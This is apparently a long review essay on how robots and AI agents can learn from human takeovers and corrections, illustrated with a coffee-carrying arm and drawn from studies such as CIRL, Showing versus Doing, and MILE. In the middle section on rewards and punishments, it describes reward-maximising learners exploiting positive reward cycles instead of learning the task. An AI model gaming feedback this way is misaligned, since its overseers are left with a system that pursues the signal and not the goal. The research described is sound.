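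A probabilistic limit goes further and never rules out any possibility completely. If the arm is programmed to assume that 90% of pushes go the right way, the owner's first pull puts the probability at 90% that she minds the laptop more. If she then pushes the other way at the same place, the probability returns to 50%, whereas strict cuts would have ruled out every possibility. The earlier figure of 0.90 for the laptop also came from a probabilistic limit.

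A probabilistic method can still learn the wrong limit if its model of interventions is wrong. Xie and colleagues (in the 2024 work on safety limits) compared their cuts with a method that treats the limit as a probability of intervening. The simulated overseer always pushed in a helpful direction, but sometimes did so well before the pendulum reached the boundary. The probabilistic method's model didn't account for these early pushes, so it learned the wrong limit, while the cuts still found the right one. Cutting can go wrong, however, if the overseer pushes in the wrong direction.

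A learner can be unsure where the limit lies and still be strict about respecting it. Suppose a supervisor steps in at a clearance of 50 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A robot that turns away at 50 cm will trigger an intervention about half the time, and one that turns away at 70 cm will do so about 2% of the time. The extra 20 cm makes little difference near a laptop, but it might leave no way through a narrow corridor.

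### What the limit belongs to

A learner also has to decide when an old limit still applies. In Xie and colleagues' drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge, and people corrected it there. The learned limit matched the top edge but left out the bottom one. It depended on both the gate and the tasks people happened to supervise. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate, and they suggest training on more varied tasks.

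Limits also differ between people. Xie and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot that some diners would let come within a foot or two, while others would want it further away. If the robot combined both groups' interventions into one limit, they would look like the work of a single inconsistent overseer, and EIL stopped improving when its overseer was inconsistent. Keeping a separate limit for each diner would work better, but the robot would have to learn from scratch with every new customer.

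How much a person tolerates also depends on the machine, and may change as she gets to know it. In McPherson and colleagues' model, the supervisor wants the robot to avoid an obstacle, and how much room she wants around it depends on how fast she thinks the robot can turn. She should let a robot she knew to be more agile come closer, although she would be just as keen to avoid a collision. A new coffee arm could therefore inherit the rule about keeping away from laptops, but it should relearn how wide a margin its owner wants.

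## Do people correct in order to teach?

When the laptop's owner pushes the arm aside, she may only want the cup out of the way, or she may also want the arm to learn something. A person is called literal if she acts to get the task done rather than to teach, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions for what an observer will learn from them. A literal learner assumes that the person is literal, while a pragmatic learner assumes that she is pedagogic and so reads her actions as messages.

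*Learning from others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) uses a simple example to show how much the purpose of an act matters. Bob presses two buttons on a box at the same time, and a light comes on. The light might need the left button, the right button or both. If Bob pressed at random, the three explanations remain equally likely.

Now suppose Bob knows the box and wants light. If the light needs both buttons, he has to press both. If it needs only one, he could press that one or both. Assuming he picks at random among the presses that work, seeing him press both raises the probability that the light needs both from a third to a half. If Bob is teaching someone how the box works, the observer can be almost certain that the light needs both, because a teacher would have pressed only one button if one were enough.

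### Reasoning about what the other will conclude

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this idea into a general model of teaching by example. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, adapted it to people who demonstrate a task. With the pragmatic learner included, the calculation has three steps:

L₀(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

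T(action | goal) ∝ L₀(goal | action)^α

L₁(goal | action) ∝ T(action | goal) × P(goal)

L₀ is the belief of a literal learner, which uses ordinary inverse planning. T is the chance that a pedagogic person picks an action, which is higher for actions that would lead the literal learner to the right goal. L₁ is the belief of a pragmatic learner, which assumes the person chose this way. The exponent α, unrelated to the α in Losey and colleagues' update rule, sets how strongly the person favours informative actions. At 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she always picks the most informative action.

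Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching someone what even numbers are. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both contain only even numbers, but a beginner who saw the first would probably think the lesson was about the number 2. A good example has to fit the right idea and also rule out the wrong ones.

The same calculation can be done for the laptop. Path A crosses it, B is a small detour and C is a wide one. With α set to 4, the results are:

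| Path | Literal learner's belief that she minds the laptop | Chance a pedagogic person picks it if she minds | Chance a pedagogic person picks it if she only wants speed | Pragmatic learner's belief that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | under 0.1% | 98% | under 0.01 |
| B | 0.66 | 27% | 2% | 0.93 |
| C | 0.84 | 73% | 0.1% | above 0.99 |

The two detours are worth the same to an owner who cares about the laptop. If she were a literal person, she would pick them equally often, but as a pedagogic person she picks the wide one 73% of the time because it shows her preference more clearly. This is why someone who is teaching might push further than the task requires.

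The small detour also becomes much stronger evidence, and the belief after B rises from 0.66 to 0.93. She could have sent a clearer message than B, but someone who wanted to teach the arm to hurry would almost never have chosen B.

These gains depend on the exponent α. With α at 2, the pragmatic learner's belief is 0.76 after B and 0.96 after C. With α at 1, it is 0.63 and 0.82, slightly lower than the literal learner's. The arm gains a lot only if it assumes that its owner chose her push very deliberately. The formula for T also leaves out her own convenience and includes only what the arm will learn. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses a fuller model in which the person weighs what she wants to get done against what she wants the observer to believe.

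Linguists and psychologists have long studied this kind of reasoning in conversation. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) models it with small sets of objects. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word says "blue". Taken literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so with α at 1 a pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 60%. Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, some of whom chose words while others bet on which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions closely matched the bets once it also accounted for how noticeable each object was.

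A push has no dictionary meaning for an observer to start from. In Ho and colleagues' account, the observer instead uses inverse planning to infer the action's literal meaning, which is the goal it would serve if nobody were watching.

### Showing a task and just doing it

*Showing versus Doing* tested whether people act differently when they want someone to learn. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where it was, and told them their bonus would depend on how well the partner then did.

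If the goal is in the upper right of the grid, a person who goes right first initially seems to be heading for the goal below it. Going up first avoids the confusion. For each of the two goals where the direction of approach mattered, people who were showing took the clearer path on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. The clearer path wasn't needed, because reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

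The second experiment, with 58 people, is closer to the coffee example because the partner had to learn a preference that would apply elsewhere. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours and stayed on them when they could have used white tiles. Those showing the task also returned to tiles they had already visited, often looping between two safe colours. They did this 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task.

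Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard algorithm for inferring reward functions. The algorithm assumed that people were just doing the task, but it still came closer to the true rewards when it learned from people who were showing. A machine can therefore benefit from a person's teaching without reasoning about their intentions.

*Communication in Action* measured the two contributions separately. New participants watched 464 routes through the coloured grid, half of them from people who had been showing, and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told some participants, but not others, that the person was trying to communicate. Most of the benefit came from what the person did, since the odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the person had been showing, but only 1.14 times as high when the participant had been told that the person was trying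 to communicate.

Showing also carried little penalty in these games. Players lost no points for extra steps, and the two groups in the coloured grid earned about the same. When an owner holds a robot's arm over her keyboard, every extra centimetre takes effort and perhaps spills coffee, so she might exaggerate less.

### Rewards and punishments as messages

Many takeovers convey only disapproval, which makes them more like a scolding than a demonstration. RLIF trains the machine to minimise this disapproval. Whether that suits human supervisors depends partly on how people use rewards and punishments. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) studied this with virtual dogs.

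Their participants taught dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden, on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The path ran up the left side and along the top. After each step, the participant responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Suppose she praises each correct step with +0.5 and scolds each wrong one with −0.5. A dog that takes these as comments on its steps learns the path, but a dog that wants as much reward as possible can get more by never going home. It walks up, up and right along the path for +1.5, goes down two tiles through the garden for −1, then steps left onto the starting tile and gets +0.5 for leaving the garden. Each loop gives it a net reward of 1, and it can repeat the loop indefinitely, which computer scientists call a positive reward cycle.

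Someone who saw rewards as incentives would avoid such a loop, either by rewarding the dog only for reaching the house or by punishing the garden more heavily. Of 39 participants who judged single steps by different dogs, 36 gave rewards that added up to a positive total around the loop, and the average total was +1.20. When 37 other people trained one dog over eight simulated days, the total was still +0.67 on the last day.

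Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) extended these experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The earlier results might have arisen because the scale mixed physical rewards with words, so the researchers gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from shock to biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one. The rewards given by 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group contained profitable loops. People apparently used even electric shocks to comment on what the dog had done.

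They then let 540 people train virtual dogs or, in one experiment, a virtual four-year-old, which actually learned from their feedback. Some of these learners were built to maximise reward, and others to treat each response as evidence about which action the trainer considered correct. People managed to teach the second kind. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but often never entered the house, because they got more reward for walking about outside. The algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well. A simulated trainer that rewarded only the arrival and punished mistakes could teach every type of learner, so the task itself was not too hard for them.

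The trainers also didn't cut their rewards when a learner exploited them. In two of the three experiments, some of the reward maximisers got slightly more reward for steps along the way. Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to communicate.

The results are stronger evidence against reinforcement than for any one kind of communication. A trainer may leave a loop in place because she hasn't noticed it or can't work out how to remove it. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 39 participants clearly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house, which neither of the researchers' models had predicted. People also reduced their rewards as a dog improved. After it had performed perfectly for seven days, the average value of the six-step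 loop was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people still rewarded the correct steps.

RLIF avoids these particular loops because it gives no positive rewards, so no cycle can earn more than 0. But like the reward-maximising dogs, it optimises the person's feedback on the task rather than the task itself.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe another difference that appears when the feedback stops. They imagine a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the student wrote them only to earn praise, he should stop once the mentor no longer reads his work. If he took the praise as information about good writing, he has a reason to continue. Likewise, a coffee arm that treated its owner's intervention as information about the route rather than a penalty would go around the laptop even when she looked away.

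### A punishment that costs nothing

If punishment works as a message, it should work without imposing a loss on the person punished. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments on this. People expected a punishment that clearly communicated disapproval but imposed no loss to be as effective as one that did impose a loss, and in some situations they preferred the kind without a loss. They readily inferred a punishment's message, and they expected someone to learn more from a punishment when its intent was easier to infer.

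These findings concern what people expect of punishment, not how well the person punished learns. They are still relevant to takeovers, because a machine receives no penalty for being interrupted until a designer assigns one, such as −1. The person who takes over hasn't chosen that penalty and may not know about it. If she expects the machine to understand why she intervened, a larger penalty won't help it do so.

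A message also depends on what the sender thinks the receiver already knows. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 people to guide a learner towards one target among 64 objects. The objects varied in six features, such as colour and shape, and each feature had two versions. The teachers could only rate the learner's choices from "very bad" to "very good". The learner was really a program that made the same first three choices for everyone. The first choice matched none of the target's features, the second matched its shape, and the third matched its shape and colour.

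On the fourth try, every version of the learner chose an object with exactly two correct features, but the features differed. These were the average ratings on a scale from −2 to +2:

| Correct features on the fourth try | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Shape, which the learner had got right twice, and one new feature | −0.27 |
| Colour, which it had got right once, and one new feature | −0.93 |
| Two new features | −1.32 |

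All three objects were equally far from the target and worth the same number of points, so the teachers were rating more than the object. They seem to have been judging whether the learner had retained what they had already taught it. A robot that treated each rating as a measure of the latest choice would misread the difference between −0.27 and −1.32. Likewise, the owner may push the arm harder the third time it crosses the laptop because it seems to have ignored her earlier corrections, even though she minds the route no more than before.

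The ratings also count against the idea that people teach as efficiently as possible. A teacher who wanted to convey the most information would have given the highest rating to the learner with two new correct features, but that learner got the lowest. Sarin and Cushman suggest that teachers prefer to establish some common ground first, because they can't be sure what the learner has understood. The three-step formula leaves out this uncertainty, since its pedagogic person knows exactly what the literal learner will conclude.

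### What a teacher leaves out

A pragmatic learner can also learn from what a teacher doesn't do. Suppose a child thinks a toy is equally likely to only squeak or to both squeak and light up, and an adult makes it squeak. A literal learner has no evidence about the light, so the probability that there isn't one stays at 0.5. A pragmatic learner reasons that a helpful teacher who knew about a light would probably have shown it too, and with α = 4 raises that probability to 0.94.

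Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested whether children reason like this. They gave 85 children aged four to six a toy made of coloured pipes. It squeaked when someone pulled a tube, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror. One group saw an adult say that she would show them how her toy worked, then make it squeak twice. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third group, the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

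| What the adult did | Time playing | Different actions tried | Other functions found, out of 3 | Share of time on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 s | 4.0 | 0.72 | 68% |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 s | 5.3 | 1.30 | 53% |
| Found the squeak by accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 1.20 | 38% |
| Showed nothing | 206 s | 6.2 | 1.15 | – |

The children who had a complete lesson explored least, as if they had concluded that there was nothing else to find. The most useful comparison is with the interrupted group, whose lesson was otherwise identical. The interruption gave the adult another reason for showing only one function, so the children could infer little from what she left out. But the statistical test compared the complete lesson with the other three groups together, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of the interruption alone.

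In a second experiment with 64 children, some overheard the lesson instead of receiving it. Children who heard the adult teach another child tried 3.9 different actions on average, not many more than the 3.1 tried by children taught directly. Those who heard her teach their own parent tried 5.3, about as many as children who saw her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment (5.1). Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children assume another child knows about as much as they do, so a lesson meant for that child is also complete for them. The researchers can't rule out that the children paid less attention when the pupil was a parent.

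People's corrections leave things out too. If the owner moves the arm away from the laptop and lets go while the cup is still tilted, a pragmatic arm may infer that the tilt is fine. That inference is reasonable if she had finished teaching, but not if the phone interrupted her or she was dealing first with the more urgent risk of the cup crossing the keyboard. The first push in Li and colleagues' grocery-bag example was incomplete in the same way. Learning from an omission requires evidence that the person was trying to teach the arm, had finished, and could have done more.

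Children in the complete-lesson group also drew a false conclusion, since the toy had three functions the adult hadn't shown them. The adult withheld these deliberately, but an ordinary overseer can just as easily leave something out because she is busy.

### Would an overseer teach without being asked?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told people to teach or gave them a role that consisted entirely of teaching. Frank and Goodman's speakers were trying to be understood, and the dog trainers expected a bonus if the dog later did well on its own. The results show that people can choose informative actions, and often do when they want someone to learn, but not that a person who grabs a robot's arm is trying to teach it.

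*Showing versus Doing* gives the closest comparison, because the people who were just doing the task knew the same rewards and moved through the same grid. They took efficient routes and rarely looped. Many overseers are probably more like them. A driver who brakes because the car ahead has stopped wants to avoid a crash, and would brake the same way if the car learned nothing from it. Similarly, the owner of the coffee arm may only want to keep the keyboard dry.

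Overseers also have less freedom than the participants did. A person moving through a coloured grid can plan her route before she starts and visit as many safe tiles as she likes. Someone who intervenes usually has to act quickly, from wherever the machine is. Even if she wants to teach, the most informative correction may be impossible from there, or she may not have time to think of it.

One push reveals little about whether it was meant to teach. Suppose the arm's model includes the fact that its owner minds the laptop and gives equal probability to her being literal or pedagogic. A wide detour raises the probability that she is teaching only to 0.61, and a small one lowers it to 0.37. Repeated pushes would reveal more. In *Communication in Action*, a model that allowed for uncertainty about people's intentions rated the routes of people who had been showing as more likely to be deliberately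 informative, but it used whole routes rather than single pushes.

A direct test would change only what overseers believe about the robot arm. Everyone would supervise the same arm and be paid for the same deliveries, but half would be told that it stores their corrections and half that it erases them after each run. If people correct partly in order to teach, the first group should push further than the task requires and perhaps intervene over small faults they could have ignored. If both groups push in the same way, there is no reason to design the arm to treat those pushes as lessons, even if the same people might teach well when asked.

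## Should a machine assume that a correction was meant to teach?

A designer has to decide how the coffee arm will interpret a push before anyone knows whether its owner means to teach. The arm will learn less than it could if it treats a lesson as only a rescue, but it will draw conclusions the push doesn't support if it assumes every rescue was meant to teach.

### Why a machine might assume it

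*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. She has a reason to teach, because she gets more reward when the robot infers the function correctly.

In their example, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

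As in *Showing versus Doing*, a person's teaching helps even a robot that assumes she is just doing the task. This was also true in the researchers' main simulation, where a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to collect reward by itself. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. The robot interpreted both kinds of demonstration literally, so the whole gain came from how the person demonstrated.

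The argument for a pragmatic robot comes from Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. In their simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot doesn't work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup. With four possible recipes, the simulated teams cooked the right one this often:

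| How reliably the person chooses well | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but in both columns the robot is right about what kind of person it is working with. They must also share a convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or, if both sides expected it, a red one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies partners who start without a convention and must build one by watching each other. Its algorithms can approach about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

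### Four pairings of person and robot

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. They cross a literal or pedagogic person with a literal or pragmatic robot (they call the latter a pedagogic robot). If U is the payoff that person and robot share, with the person named first, then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

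The proof takes three steps, one for each sign:

- The pragmatic robot is by definition the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with her.
- A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and Milli and Dragan assume only that this doesn't make things worse than if she had acted literally.
- The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with her.

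A pragmatic robot with a literal person therefore never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. Milli and Dragan write that it always does worse, but their inequalities allow ties. The laptop example can produce a tie if the arm only has to name the owner's likelier motive, because the literal and pragmatic readings then give the same answer for each of the three paths.

The readings come apart when the arm's confidence matters. Suppose that after a push it can adopt a general rule to keep drinks away from electronics. The rule gains 1 if the owner minds having coffee above her laptop and loses 4 if she only wanted speed, because it slows down every later delivery. The arm should then adopt the rule only if it is at least 80% sure that she minds. A literal arm does so after a wide detour (0.84) but not after a small one (0.66). A pragmatic arm does so after either, because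 the small detour already takes it to 0.93. If the two motives are equally common, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal arm | Pragmatic arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic owner | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Literal owner | 0.05 | −0.20 |

If the owner was only saving her laptop, the pragmatic arm infers too much from her correction. It estimates that a rule adopted after a small detour will be wrong about one time in 15, but the rule is actually wrong about one time in three.

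The theorem doesn't determine which arm to build, because it compares two mismatches that involve different people, and a designer chooses only the robot. In this example, the pragmatic reading gains about 0.10 with a pedagogic owner and loses about 0.25 with a literal one, so it does better on average than the literal reading only if about 72% or more of owners are teaching. The cut-off would be different with other payoffs, but a designer who can't estimate how many people teach has a good reason to prefer the literal arm, because its worst result is better.

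### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on routes from the coloured grid in *Showing versus Doing*, where 60 people had either just done the task or shown it to a learner. The robots had to pick the right reward function out of eight from each route. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot paired with people who were just doing the task did significantly worse than the literal robot paired with people who were teaching.

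But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the people who were teaching, which the theorem doesn't predict. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the pragmatic robot got no measurable benefit from assuming that people were teaching, even when they were. When the researchers replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

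Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had acted literally anyway, so they checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulated population with the same 70% share of pedagogic people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

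This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot is less affected by them. The pedagogic model they used had been tuned to these same people, so a robot in somebody's kitchen would have a less accurate one.

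### Better predictions, worse guesses

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more realistic model of people, in which a person takes each step pedagogically with some probability and literally otherwise. With that probability at one half, this mixture predicted the teachers' routes far better than either pure model, but the robot that used it was no better at inferring the reward function.

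Their small example of how this can happen also works for the coffee arm. Suppose nine people push the arm. Three are in a hurry: two of them push it forward and one makes a small detour. The other six care about the laptop: two of them make a small detour and four make a wide one. An accurate model has all these proportions right, while an inaccurate one assumes that people who care about the laptop make the small detour two times out of three instead of one in three.

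Under both models, a forward push always means hurry and a wide detour always means the person minds the laptop, so only small detours are ambiguous. For these, the accurate model gives even odds that the person minds the laptop. The other model predicts pushes less well but makes the better inference here, because it gives odds of two to one, and two of the three people who made a small detour did mind the laptop.

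The less accurate model does better here because two errors cancel. The robot starts by treating the two motives as equally common, although minding the laptop is twice as common among these people as the other motive. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would also give two to one. So the example is a reason not to judge a model of people by its predictions alone, but it doesn't show that accuracy is useless.

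Other researchers have studied how much a wrong model of the person can distort what a robot learns. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which robots learned from people with various biases. Assuming the wrong kind of person did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward because it is the only one she can see, and a robot that assumes she looked further will conclude that she likes it. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a small error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

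### When a literal robot can't be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan that a literal reading can leave a person with no way to correct the robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds another. The shape may need both new blocks at the side, or it may be a mixed shape that needs one at the side and one on top.

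Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability b of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted this shape had to do that, while someone who wanted the mixed shape would have done it half the time. Even if it assumes that she never makes mistakes, its new belief is

2b ÷ (1 + b)

which is 0.33. It still thinks the mixed shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and builds the wrong thing. If she had started on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the mixed shape. Whenever b is below a third, nothing she can do gets her the shape she wants.

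A pragmatic robot assumes that someone who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top, since that removes all doubt and takes no extra effort. When the person places a block at the side instead, the robot infers that they want the other shape and completes it correctly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true in this example, but a more responsive robot isn't necessarily right more often. Suppose people actually want both blocks at the side 20% of the time. A literal person who wants the mixed shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. It succeeds with 60% of literal people, while the literal robot succeeds with 80%. With pedagogic people, the pragmatic robot always succeeds and the literal robot again succeeds 80% of the time,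 so Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds.

An average, however, hides a difference in how the robots fail. Someone who learns that starting on top signals the mixed shape can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but nothing she learns will get her the side shape from the literal robot if it starts with such a low belief. This is a strong argument for the pragmatic reading when the person has only one move and can learn the convention. The argument is weaker for the coffee arm, because the owner can push again, and repeated pushes also change a literal arm's belief. The evidence so far comes from mathematics and simulations, with no human participants.

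### Looking for signs of teaching

The choice between the readings matters less if the machine can tell when someone is teaching. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) designed a learner that does something similar with language. They asked 99 people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. An adviser could tell a tourist which mushroom to take or say how good or bad a feature, such as spots, was. Some tourists would visit only the patch the adviser could see, and others would go on to one or three unseen patches.

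If a tourist will make H choices, the model scores a piece of advice by

(1 ÷ H) × reward at this patch + (1 − 1 ÷ H) × average reward at later patches

People mostly gave instructions when only the visible patch mattered, and descriptions otherwise. The learner can therefore use the form of the advice to infer H, and with it how widely to apply what it has heard. The researchers compared several learners on all 2,772 pieces of advice:

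| What the learner assumes about H | Average reward at later patches |
|---|---|
| Nothing, takes the words at face value | 0.79 |
| A fixed value (two versions, H = 1 and H = 4) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| The true value, which the researchers supply | 0.93 |
| Unknown, so infers it from the advice | 0.94 |

Inferring the person's purpose worked better than guessing it. It even worked slightly better than being told the purpose, because people didn't follow the theory exactly. When the learners also learned from their own experience, the one that had been told H had the smallest losses.

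The pragmatic learners all beat the literal one here. This seems to contradict Milli and Dragan partly because the two literal learners differ. The one here only obeys an instruction and infers nothing from it about what the adviser values. Milli and Dragan's literal robot does make such inferences, so it more closely resembles the version that fixes H at 1. All the advisers here were also trying to help a learner, and the only uncertainty was how far ahead they were thinking.

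Pushes don't come in two such convenient forms, so a robot arm would have to look for other signs, such as an exaggerated detour, a push when nothing was in danger, or a spoken remark. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a simulated learner watches a tutor draw coloured balls. The learner concludes that the tutor is deliberately avoiding the most common colour only after five unlikely demonstrations in a row, a pattern that a single rescue can't provide.

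Sometimes the situation shows that a takeover was probably not meant to teach the agent anything. According to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people step in to fix mistakes or enforce preferences, but also to get an agent past a drop-down menu or a captcha that it can't handle. An agent that recognises such an obstacle has a good explanation for the takeover and shouldn't try to infer preferences from how the person clicked.

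When the signs are unclear, the arm can keep both models and weight them. If it gives equal probability to a literal and a pedagogic owner, a small detour brings its belief that she minds the laptop to 0.74, below the 0.8 it needs for the general rule, so it waits. Milli and Dragan's mixture failed, but they scored only the robot's best guess, so their result doesn't rule out this approach. In the laptop example, the mixture lowers the arm's confidence without changing its best guess.

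Another way is to learn from recordings how people behave around an assistant, without deciding in advance whether they teach. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The researchers recorded five people building houses, half the time with an expert helper, and trained a model to imitate them. They combined this model with planning, so that it built about as fast as real people, and then trained an assistant to work with it.

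Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. In one case, the assistant built the walls of a house too high. The player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. A pragmatic reading is supposed to make this kind of generalization from one correction possible, but a literal learner that knew what houses usually look like might have done the same. The researchers didn't compare the two readings.

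### Asking about the preference

The machine can also ask. A useful question for the coffee arm would be "Should I keep drinks away from your other devices too?", since the answer settles whether to adopt the rule, regardless of whether she was trying to teach it.

A mistaken pragmatic reading makes the arm less likely to ask. After a small detour, a literal arm wouldn't adopt the rule without asking, so its expected gain from a truthful answer is 0.66. A pragmatic arm would adopt the rule anyway, and its expected gain is only 0.27. If an interruption is a loss of 0.5 to the owner, the literal arm asks and the pragmatic arm doesn't, so the pragmatic arm misses the chance to find out that she wasn't teaching.

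Questions can be short. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which is about querying databases in ordinary language, builds on what linguists call pragmatic repair, in which people often start with a brief description and add detail only when the listener still can't tell what they mean. Similarly, the arm could wait until the coffee is safely on the table and then ask about one nearby tablet.

Even a learner designed to be pragmatic can benefit from confirmation. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) found that a simulated robot learned to arrange blocks faster when its teacher was pedagogic and it was pragmatic. But in every version, the teacher told the robot whether it had guessed the goal correctly, and the robot kept only the demonstrations whose goal it had guessed. The owner of a coffee arm doesn't give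 this confirmation unless the arm asks for it.

Language models can easily ask what a user meant, but they may fail to act on what they have already inferred. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested six models on messages whose sender wanted either recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier could read the sender's intent from the internal activity of all six, yet three didn't act on it by default. They might, for example, criticise the code of someone who had shared a finished project and wanted recognition. These messages weren't corrections, but if the same gap exists for corrections, a coding agent could infer that a user only wanted to get past one obstacle and still treat the takeover as a general instruction.

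## When do people step in, and how good are their corrections?

The penalty and limit readings work only if people step in close to the moment when something goes wrong, and the demonstration reading works only if they act well once they have control. Researchers have often assumed both and tested their methods on simulated overseers that behave this way. Since 2025, several groups have compared these assumptions with recordings of people supervising robots and software agents.

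### Stepping in when you expect to do better

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) describes a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person watching would probably intervene, because she expects the robot to knock the jar off. If the jar were plastic, she might not bother. Her decision depends on what she expects the robot to do and on how bad the result would be. She has to predict what it will do because robots don't usually announce each movement in advance.

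The model turns this into a formula:

P(intervention) = F(Q(her action) − Q(what she expects of the robot) − c)

Q is the value of taking an action now, as in RLIF, and c is the effort of intervening. If the person isn't sure what the robot will do, the second Q is an average over the possibilities. F is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, such as 16% at −1, 50% at 0 and 84% at 1.

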